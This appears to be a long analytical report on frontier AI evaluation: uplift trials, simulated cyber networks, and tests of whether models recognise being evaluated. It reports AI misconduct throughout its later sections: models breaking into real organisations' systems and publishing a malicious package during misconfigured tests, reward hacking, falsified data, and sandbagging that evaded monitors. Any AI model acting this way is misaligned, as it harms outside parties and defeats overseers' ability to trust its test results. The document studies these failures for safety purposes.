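The difference on the core tasks was not significant, but models may still have made a difference. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. At the top of the confidence interval, models would raise the success rate from 6.6 per cent to about 17 per cent. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8 per cent would succeed without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the success rate they found, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

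The trial does provide useful evidence against very large effects for novices using mid-2025 models. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a ratio of 5 as an example of the smallest uplift that should worry evaluators, and the whole interval lies well below that.

In the secondary results, the AI group did better on four of the five tasks and succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier. But the *P* values come from one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, and the researchers compared several tasks, which makes a chance finding more likely. The evidence on cell culture is therefore only suggestive.

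The estimate of 1.42 comes from a statistical model that the researchers chose after seeing the results. The model combines all five tasks and assumes that AI's effects on them are related, so the good results in cell culture raise the estimate for tasks that few people completed. The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if more people in one group start a task, that group tends to stay ahead at each later step.

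The participants' experience helps explain why high test scores did not lead to more success. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, or any other resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone do it. In the DNA task, the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones. Heavy users did no better at cell culture than light users. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less confident in the models, while the group without them became more confident that AI would have helped.

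Zhang and colleagues tested several of the same models, so the difference between their large effect and the small laboratory effect probably comes more from the tasks than from the models. The comparison is rough because the participants and measures also differed. Researchers at Los Alamos expected such a difference. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), their pilot study of staff with no laboratory experience, starts from the view that a lack of skill often holds untrained people back more than a lack of knowledge does.

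### Newer models and better-trained people

A pair of cyber studies from the research institute RAND shows that a null result can go out of date quickly. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had 157 people attempt three simulated attacks between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use AI models. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical skills, but most of the uplift estimates were not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI.

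RAND published those results on 28 May 2026. Four weeks later, it published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself, on the same challenges using two newer models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and the human mainly dealt with stalled processes.

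The follow-up had no novices in it, so it measured capability and not uplift, though with so little left for a person to do, a novice's lack of skill would hardly matter. It also changed both the models and the way of using them at the same time. The newest models in the trial dated from August 2025, and the follow-up tested what was available in April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that commissioned the trial, reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would have roughly tripled in those eight months.

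Laboratory biology may change more slowly, because an agent that can type commands still cannot handle cells. Newer models might correct the wrong DNA sequences that held back participants in 2025, but novices would still have to learn the manual work or find a machine to do it. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do once others have built tools around the models.

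The trial also provides little evidence about experts. Suppose a project needs both a correct design and competent handwork, and a model raises the chance of a correct design from 30 to 90 per cent. A novice whose handwork succeeds 5 per cent of the time would go from a 1.5 per cent chance of success to 4.5 per cent. With 75 novices in each group, a trial would find about one success without AI and three with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A person whose handwork succeeds 60 per cent of the time would go from 18 to 54 per cent. Real experts would probably start with better designs and so gain less, but a trial that finds little benefit for novices doesn't rule out a large one for experts.

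The evidence does not settle whether novices or people with more training gain more from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with university-level training may benefit more because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. RAND's trial is weak evidence for the opposite, since novices gained more on the easiest attack. In an article for METR (2026), a researcher who worked on the laboratory trial calls for pilot studies of expert uplift to begin now. These will be harder to run than studies of novices, because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

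Even a well-measured uplift does not translate directly into risk. Experts and forecasters surveyed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* thought that a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial would go with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement, and a similar survey had overestimated how well the trial's AI group would do, predicting that 27 per cent would complete the core tasks, about five times the share that did. Developers have to make similar judgements when they set biology thresholds.

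### Forecasting uplift from benchmark scores

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR's article, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. Vaccaro and colleagues propose to fill the gaps between trials with a regression, a formula fitted to past results. In its simplest form, it is

*U* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*B*₁ + *β*₂*B*₂ + …

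where *U* is the uplift ratio, each *B* is a model's score on a public benchmark, and the *β*s are constants. Suppose that past trials gave *U* = 1 + 0.02*B* for a single benchmark. A model that scored 40 would have a forecast uplift of 1.8, and one that scored 60 would have 2.2. Developers could then save expensive trials for spot checks and for models whose forecast passed a set limit.

The method assumes that a given score always corresponds to the same amount of help. In the studies of 2025 and 2026, however, similar models helped much more with written questions than with laboratory work, so the amount of help depends on the task. It also depends on how people use the models. A formula fitted to RAND's trial of chatbots would not have been based on any data about agents. Each kind of task, user and tool would probably need its own formula, which leaves fewer trials for fitting each one.

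Benchmarks on which models already score near the maximum would also distort the forecast. Epoch AI reports that many of the benchmarks first used to compare GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview had this problem, so the scores did not show how much better the April version of Mythos Preview was at turning software flaws into working attacks. A regression based on those scores would have forecast almost the same uplift for both models.

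The greatest difficulty is that there are so few trials. Anthropic has published ratios of 1.32, 1.82 and 1.97 for three models on one virus-planning exercise. A formula with a constant and two benchmarks could fit almost any three results exactly, even if the benchmarks had nothing to do with biology. Because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, even a dozen trials might not be enough to tell which benchmarks matter.

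To check the harmless tasks used in such trials, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring pairs of tasks for similarity, then testing whether uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. In their worked example, a pair with a similarity of 0.78 has an 88 per cent chance of passing the test, but with the same constants a pair with no similarity would have a 68 per cent chance. These numbers are only illustrative, though the test is lenient because it requires a correlation of just 0.25, at which uplift on one task explains about 6 per cent of the variation in uplift on the other. The procedure also requires measurements on the target task, which nobody can ethically make for a real weapon. Researchers would therefore have to check harmless tasks against other harmless tasks and assume that the pattern extends to dangerous ones.

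To test the regression fairly, its users would need to publish a forecast, then repeat an earlier trial with the same tasks, kind of participant and comparison group. The forecast should also be more accurate than the simplest alternative, that uplift will be the same as last time. METR's article proposes about two large trials a year, so ten results would take five years. Researchers could get results sooner by running one trial in which several groups use models of different ages.

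However, each of those groups would need enough people to detect an effect. The laboratory trial had about 75 per group, too few to reliably detect even a tripling of the odds of success on its core tasks. Researchers could choose an easier outcome, such as cell culture, at which more than half of participants succeed, but they would learn less about a complete project. Until such data exist, the regression is a reasonable way to decide which model to test first, but a low forecast is a poor reason to skip a trial.

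### Simulated networks and defended ones

Cyber evaluators can get closer to the real task than biology evaluators can. A simulated network runs working software, so an attack that succeeds there would also succeed on a real network with the same weaknesses and no defenders. AISI built a simulated network of about 20 machines called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

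In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete success at The Last Ones. The model finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. By May, a newer version had finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a second network that no model had completed before. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better at The Last Ones, but one success at Cooling Tower is enough to show that such an attack is possible, just as one good flight was enough for the Orion model.

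Both simulations begin after the attacker has gained access to the network. As late as July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that they lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts. A hypothetical calculation shows how much this could matter. If each of the 32 steps had a 3 per cent chance of alerting defenders who then stopped the attack, a model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time without defenders would succeed about 23 per cent of the time. If the chance of an alert were 10 per cent per step, it would succeed about 2 per cent of the time.

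The simulations can also understate what models can do. If a model isn't penalised for setting off alarms, it has no incentive to avoid them, so the alarms it sets off in the test may not show how well it could hide. AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and results were still improving at that limit, which a well-funded attacker could exceed.

There is much less public evidence on defended systems. In April, AISI said that it would build networks with active monitoring and real-time response to attacks, but no post listed on AISI's *Blog* up to 26 October 2026 announces results from them. Over two weeks, AISI's engineers used models to search a staging copy of the institute's own research platform for faulty settings, and AISI reports that they found and fixed several real problems. This shows that models can find weaknesses in a system that professionals maintain. But the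 engineers were helping the models, and nobody had to turn a weakness into a complete attack while defenders tried to stop it.

In the incidents of 2026, such as the one in AISI's *Incident Report*, agents under test acted against real organisations, but these were not controlled trials of anyone's defences either. The simulations are good evidence that the best models can take over small, weakly defended networks once inside. Evaluators do not yet have even a rough public success rate for well-defended networks. Sperisen and colleagues also point out that AI may be strengthening defenders, so a test against the defences of 2025 could overstate the danger to an organisation that has since improved its own.

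## Testing how a model is inclined to behave

A model that can take over a network may never try to, so evaluators also test propensity. They put a model in a situation where it could cheat, deceive its user or exceed its authority, and see what it does.

Unlike an Orion plate, a language model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested. The text it is given may contain clues, such as a customer with an odd name or a secret file that is too easy to find.

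A made-up example shows how far this could distort a result. Suppose a model abuses its access in 10 per cent of the opportunities it classifies as real work, and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests and mistakes 10 per cent of real work for tests, evaluators will see abuse in 2 per cent of their trials, while users will experience it in 9 per cent of real opportunities. If the model learns to recognise 99 per cent of tests, the rate in trials will fall to 0.1 per cent, but the rate for users will still be 9 per cent.

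A test can also make a model look worse than it is. If the model concludes that the situation isn't real, it may do things it would otherwise avoid.

Capability tests have a related weakness, because a model might do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes tests in which Astra did this and monitors built to detect it failed to catch it. OpenAI had told the model to underperform, so the tests show that Astra can do so undetected but are not evidence that it does so unasked.

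### Asking a model whether it was a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) by showing nine models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asking which were which. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), the best model scored 0.83 overall, and the top score on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks was 0.95.

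Each score is an AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Asking "Was this a test?" may itself make a model suspicious, but the score depends only on how the transcripts rank, so it stays the same if the question raises suspicion equally for both kinds.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer material, 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. The 12 models they tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model did best.

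They also found two sources of error in the method. The first is that a set of questions that works well for one model can understate another's awareness by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models in the study. The second is which model wrote the real transcripts. Every model they compared rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. An evaluator who takes real conversations from one company's model and test transcripts from another's may therefore be measuring a difference in writing style.

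A model that can spot a test when asked may not notice one without being prompted, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on what a model would notice by itself. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked. Evaluators can get a lower bound by counting how often a model mentions being tested in its chain of thought, the text it writes while working on a problem. The count is a lower bound because a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

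### Does awareness grow with size?

If models' awareness of being tested rose smoothly with size, developers could forecast it as they forecast loss. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported such a trend in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activity inside each network as it read a prompt, rather than questioning the model, and looked for a pattern that separated tests from ordinary use. The separation improved with size, roughly following a power law. But they left out the Qwen family, which did not fit the trend, saying that its training data might have included benchmark material.

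Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, restored Qwen to the set of models tested, using six sizes of Qwen 2.5, three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2. Two checks found no sign that the Qwen models had memorised the benchmark. Qwen's scores went up and down with size, falling from 0.79 at 3 billion parameters to 0.69 at 7 billion, then rising to 0.75 at 14 billion. Gemma 2's scores fell steadily, from 0.76 at 2 billion to 0.59 at 27 billion.

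Manek's result makes a general law unlikely. Each score comes from 400 test items, so a difference of two or three hundredths could be chance, but the fall in Gemma's scores is much too large to be. Both studies also used the best-scoring layer of each network, which should have favoured a rising trend, because larger networks have more layers and so more chances of a high score.

The internal signal was also a poor guide to what the models could report. The smallest Llama model in Manek's study had the clearest signal, at 0.87, but did no better than guessing when asked directly. Neither study included a frontier model, so the rise that Li and colleagues found from older to newer frontier models is better evidence about such models, though the newer ones differ from the older ones in much more than size.

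### What evaluators found in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute tried to make its tests harder for models to recognise as tests. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as a research assistant at an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. Another model played the staff and the computer system. They found no sabotage, but acknowledged that a model might sabotage research only when it was very confident of escaping detection.

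Counting how often a model mentions that it might be in a test can mislead. A preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned this about half as often as the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an evaluator who only read the transcripts would have concluded that awareness had fallen. But when the group asked the models directly, the newer one was slightly better at telling these tests from real work.

Souly and colleagues also examined what made the tests recognisable. When they ran ordinary programming tasks through their simulator, the models could hardly distinguish the results from real work. The best model was right 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were so high. The group argues that suspicion caused by high stakes makes a test less misleading than other kinds would, since a real task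 with the same stakes should make the model equally suspicious. That is reasonable if real high-stakes tasks look like the simulated ones. But a real assignment might come with months of correspondence and familiar colleagues, and a model could learn to look for those.

Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100, a rate about 200 times higher. Astra's reasoning also mentioned being tested in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how long OpenAI let it think. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" either way, given this awareness and the short testing period. Ivanov reports on LessWrong that Apollo had already cited awareness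 as a reason it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6.

| Test | Model | Cases in which the model mentioned being tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage scenarios, with reasoning (Souly and colleagues) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.3% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 (preview) | 17.1% |
| Apollo's deception tests (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Replayed programming tasks (OpenAI) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
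| | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |

The rates are comparable only within each test, because the groups used different scenarios and counting methods. The two Apollo figures are for the same reasoning setting.

In its June 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. Sol had reasoned about its test environment, and OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to conceal evidence. If a model like that scored better, it might be behaving better or hiding its bad behaviour better, and METR argues that evaluators need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell which.

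OpenAI has tried to avoid the problem by replaying real work. It took 54,218 programming tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation unchanged up to the last turn, and had Astra and Sol each continue from there. A third model simulated the computer system's responses. Monitors flagged seriously misaligned behaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

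These replays are probably the most realistic propensity test that any developer has described in detail, because real employees wrote the requests. They still contain clues that they are tests. When OpenAI asked a model to pick the original from pairs of real and replayed transcripts, it picked Astra's replay 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the two were indistinguishable. Astra also mentioned testing about 13 times as often as the models in the original conversations had. Leaving out every task on which either model mentioned a test did not reduce Astra's advantage. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its chain of thought, so Astra may have recognised some of the remaining tasks as tests without saying so.

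### Models trained to misbehave

Evaluators can check whether they would notice a bad trait by training a model to have it. They call the result a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. Model organisms are often much smaller than frontier models, which makes them subscale proxies, like the vehicles at Point Loma.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on narrow collections of harmful advice, such as bad medical advice, and then asked them about unrelated subjects. Up to 40 per cent of the answers were misaligned, for example expressing hostility to people. The spread of a narrow fault to general behaviour is called emergent misalignment, and the group found it in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

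Anthropic made a much larger one by training a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the work as intended. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company then tested the variant in a simplified simulation of a real incident, in which OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The simulated task had no honest solution. The variant attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

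The width of the error bar on the 38 per cent figure suggests about 50 runs. If the ordinary models had the same number, zero attacks would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent. The variant's rate is still clearly higher than the others', which is good evidence that training that rewards cheating can make a model willing to attack outsiders.

A model organism is not evidence that an ordinary frontier model will develop the trait. The researchers chose the training, so 38 or 40 per cent measures how well they produced the fault, not how often it would arise in ordinary training. A half-billion-parameter model may also misbehave for simpler reasons than a frontier model would, and a fix that works on the small model may fail on the larger one.

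Defenders of the method reply that its main use is to give researchers a case in which they know the answer, and that it was never meant to estimate frequency. An inspector checking whether an X-ray machine can find cracks will test it on metal with a known crack, however the crack got there. A detection method that misses a trait the researchers put in deliberately is unlikely to find one that arose by accident.

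They can also point out that the cause arises to some extent in ordinary training of frontier models. When five recent Claude models were trained, Anthropic's automated graders flagged roughly 2 to 4 per cent of episodes as ones in which the model recognised a rule, argued its way round it and broke it. These cases were mild and did not become more common as training went on. Nobody has shown how much of this behaviour a model can be exposed to in training before the severe form of the trait appears.

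### Simulations that were real

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. The company reported a fourth case in September. All four happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, in which a model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and the model could reach the real internet.

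The models went wrong in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, recognised the company was real, and assumed it was part of the exercise. It made the same mistake in four runs. An internal research model checked whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded it was a complete replica, and stopped when it discovered the error, but in most of Anthropic's replays from that point it carried on. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and repeatedly tried to give up. A fault in the test software prevented it from stopping, and it eventually broke into a third party's system.

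Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and all of them probably belonged to security companies that scan new packages. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and treated signs that it was on the real internet as proof that the simulation was elaborate.

In July, Anthropic had largely accepted such statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, it had withdrawn that account and said it should not have made strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they wrote. It now attributed their behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue.

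This is supported partly by a test in which separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the outputs from the incident one at a time. The copies judged 79 per cent of them to come from real systems, whereas the model had said so about only 1 per cent during the incident. The comparison is less damning than it looks, because the copies didn't see the earlier context, including the instructions that described a simulation. Anthropic also notes that much of its training takes place in simulated environments, so a model may have learned to expect one. If a model has encountered 999 simulations for every real system, evidence that is 100 times more likely to appear in a real system than in a simulation should still leave it only 9 per cent confident that the system is real.

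The replays make the model's behaviour harder to excuse. Anthropic returned to the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that possibility rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it still went beyond the exercise in about 45 per cent, as often as before. A model acting on an honest mistake should have become more careful. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated one.

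Opus 4.7 responded to different information. More evidence that the company was real did not change its behaviour, because it had already accepted that. The model engaged with the company's system in 69 per cent of replays, but this fell to 23 per cent with a notice that access was not permitted and to zero with a direct prohibition. Two models that look equally reckless in a summary may therefore need different tests and training.

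Evaluators usually take the boundary between a proxy and its target for granted. At Point Loma the boundary was physical, because two pounds of chemical explosive could not become a nuclear bomb. In these exercises it was a network setting, and when that setting was wrong, the test became real while everyone involved still treated it as a test. Calling the exercise a simulation made this worse, because it gave the models a reason to dismiss evidence that it was real. A model can also break the boundary itself, as OpenAI's models did in July.

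The incidents are not enough to calculate a rate of misbehaviour. Anthropic found the first three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which a model might have had internet access. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, but nobody knows how many of the other runs had access, or a task hard enough that a model might use it. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal the problem, because none combined an impossible task with mixed signs about whether the situation was real. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low", partly because of the incidents.

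Anthropic then built simulations of the incidents to see how other models would behave. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1. The newer models seem better, but the percentages are hard to interpret because in every harmful run the model had correctly described at least part of the situation as fake. Such a test cannot distinguish a model that would do harm only in a simulation from one that would convince itself that any situation was a simulation.

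The UK institute had the same difficulty with GPT-6 Astra. In the institute's simulated exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. Astra often wrote that the environment might be simulated, and OpenAI says the institute does not yet know how much this affected Astra's actions.

Evaluators could settle the question by giving a model access to real systems, but any harm it did would then be real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one such case. The UK institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and on 4 August it reported that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

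## What a passed or failed proxy test lets one conclude

A developer usually has to make decisions about a model before anyone has resolved the doubts about its tests. It bases those decisions on three kinds of claims drawn from the results: that something can happen at all (a possibility claim), that a system can do at least a certain amount (a lower bound), and that it can do at most a certain amount (an upper bound).

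A passed proxy test is direct evidence that a system can do what was tested, and that its ability is at least as great as the test required. For example, a model took over the UK AI Security Institute's simulated Cooling Tower network in 3 of 10 attempts, so it should sometimes succeed against any real network that is no harder to attack.

If the model had failed all ten times, the reason might have been a lack of skill, but it might also have been poor tools or too few attempts. An evaluator who wants to infer an upper bound on what the model could do in the world needs four premises:

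1. The proxy is no harder than the target.
2. Elicitation was adequate, meaning that the evaluators brought out the model's full capability.
3. The model tried.
4. Later tools and training will not add much.

If each of the four premises independently has a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 66 per cent. If any premise is false, the test no longer supports the upper bound, though the bound may still be correct.

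This difference can be missed because both results are called a "pass". An Orion plate passed a test by surviving it, which put a lower bound on its strength. An AI model usually passes a test for dangerous capabilities by failing at the dangerous task, so the conclusion drawn from the pass depends on all four premises.

### When failure shows inability

A proxy can be easier than its target in one way and harder in another. The institute's simulated networks, for instance, had no defenders but limited the tokens for each attempt, so a failure there does not give a reliable upper bound on a model's ability. Evaluators can get a more reliable one by making the task easier, such as by giving the model hints or starting it halfway through. If the model still fails, it would probably fail at the full task too.

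According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, developers commonly state an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities so that evaluations do not underestimate them, but this is hard to do. Mowshowitz argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no test team can draw out as much as the internet will after release, so developers should set their thresholds to allow for the difference.

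A test with only a few attempts can miss a danger that appears when thousands of agents work on a task. OpenAI combined 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Suppose one agent has a one in 5,000 chance of completing some dangerous task. Ten attempts would almost certainly all fail, but 10,000 independent attempts would have an 86 per cent chance of at least one success. Agents that share what they learn might do better.

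Evaluators can check how fully they have elicited a model's ability by increasing their effort and watching the score. If ten times the computing time raises the score from 20 to 30 per cent, and another tenfold increase raises it only to 31, they may be near the limit of that method. If the second increase raises it to 40 instead, they have not found an upper bound. Even if the score levels off, a different method might still do better.

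Whether the model tried is harder to check. GPT-6 Astra underperformed when told to, and OpenAI's monitors didn't catch it, so a lack of visible cheating is weak evidence of effort. Evaluators can compare a model's score on dangerous tasks with its score on harmless ones of similar difficulty, since an unexplained drop would be suspicious. They can also train the model briefly on correct answers to similar problems. If its score then jumps, it probably already had the ability. Neither check is conclusive, because the harmless tasks may be easier, and a model could underperform on both.

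Later improvements can quickly make a result out of date. For example, an agent completed the simulated attacks that almost everyone in RAND's chatbot trial had failed to complete. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports a similar jump outside the laboratory. New models abruptly increased the number of real vulnerabilities that people found in some critical software by over 1,000 per cent.

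An upper bound should therefore have an expiry date. A company that runs a model on its own computers can retest it and withdraw it if necessary. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters, so the company cannot withdraw it after release and users can keep retraining it for years. Bengio and colleagues want developers to test open-weight models for the worst case before release, including by deliberately retraining them for harmful uses.

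### Thresholds and safety margins

Developers connect these claims to decisions through capability thresholds, which are levels of capability that they have said in advance will require stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. In its account of Claude Mythos 5.1, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 capabilities if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

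OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a model that has reached High until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

A developer may need only one convincing demonstration to show that a model has crossed a threshold, because a lower bound on the model's capability is enough. Showing that the model has not crossed it requires an upper bound. A company that waits for proof of danger will therefore tend to act late.

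A safety margin compensates for this by having the developer act at a score below the dangerous level. Suppose that harm becomes likely at a score of 80, that weak elicitation could hide up to 10 points, and that new tools could add 5 before the next test. The developer should then act at 65, although this will restrict some models whose true level is well below 80. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and consider both under-elicitation and later improvements in capability.

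This calculation needs a scale for how nearly a model can replace a rare expert, and nobody has a good one. Companies have used judgement instead. The LessWrong post *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to fall short of the CB-2 threshold but still took protective measures against CB-2 risks, which in effect added an unquantified safety margin. The post proposes intermediate warning levels based on how far a model removes the bottlenecks that hold back a weapons project. These levels would make the margin easier for outsiders to check, though each would need its own tests.

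By contrast, the version of Anthropic's policy adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the safety report on Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 2* also reports that Mythos Preview reached the top of the scale on many concrete tests. Once a model gets nearly everything right, a test provides no upper bound on its ability, so Anthropic had good reason to use other evidence. But outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a company has kept a promise to weigh all the evidence together.

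The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends setting thresholds in advance where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, and keeping the means to roll a system back or shut it down. Fixed thresholds are crude, but they are worth using for harms of that kind because a company that has already spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to judge its risks acceptable.

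Developers can also act before the evidence is complete. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning and began rewriting its safety rules. The headline is more definite than OpenAI's disclosure. The pause was also partly a response to the Hugging Face break-in, so it does not show how OpenAI would have responded to a worrying score alone.

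### The biology judgement on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic has found CB-2 increasingly hard to rule out. It judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". In November 2026, it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold either.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes evidence from the company's safety report. Participants, including teams of experts, worked with Mythos 5.2 on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not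 have finished within 16 hours without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same in the rare earths scenario.

Those figures measure how much the model helped, so they support a lower bound. The evidence for an upper bound came from the quality of the work. No report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

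That upper bound has weaknesses. The teams had significant trouble with the product and its tools, which Anthropic did not necessarily attribute to the model's own limits, so better software might have produced better reports. A state weapons programme would also have far more than 16 hours. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, which examines the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, raises the issue that the assessment depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. A company cannot easily repeat these whenever someone builds a better tool around the model.

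Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 should not have triggered CB-2, because the improvement was modest, but he wants Anthropic to explain what result would have triggered it. He also expects someone to eventually find a way around the models' characteristic failures, which would produce a step change. He is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

His doubt is well founded if a single weakness is holding the scores down. Suppose a model produces many good ideas but cannot separate them from bad ones. Its reports will get low marks for feasibility, and these may rise only slightly from one version to the next. A tool that reliably sorted the ideas could then raise the marks sharply, which the earlier trend would not have predicted. If Anthropic built the tool, its next expert exercise would probably reveal the change before a release, but if users built it six months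 after a release, the exercise done before that release would have missed the change.

### The price of caution

Bengio and colleagues think ordinary tests can understate the worst case. They want evaluations that still work when a model can tell it is being tested and may hide harmful abilities. They also report that models have surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and that people can consistently circumvent the safeguards. A low score or a working filter is therefore less reassuring than it seems.

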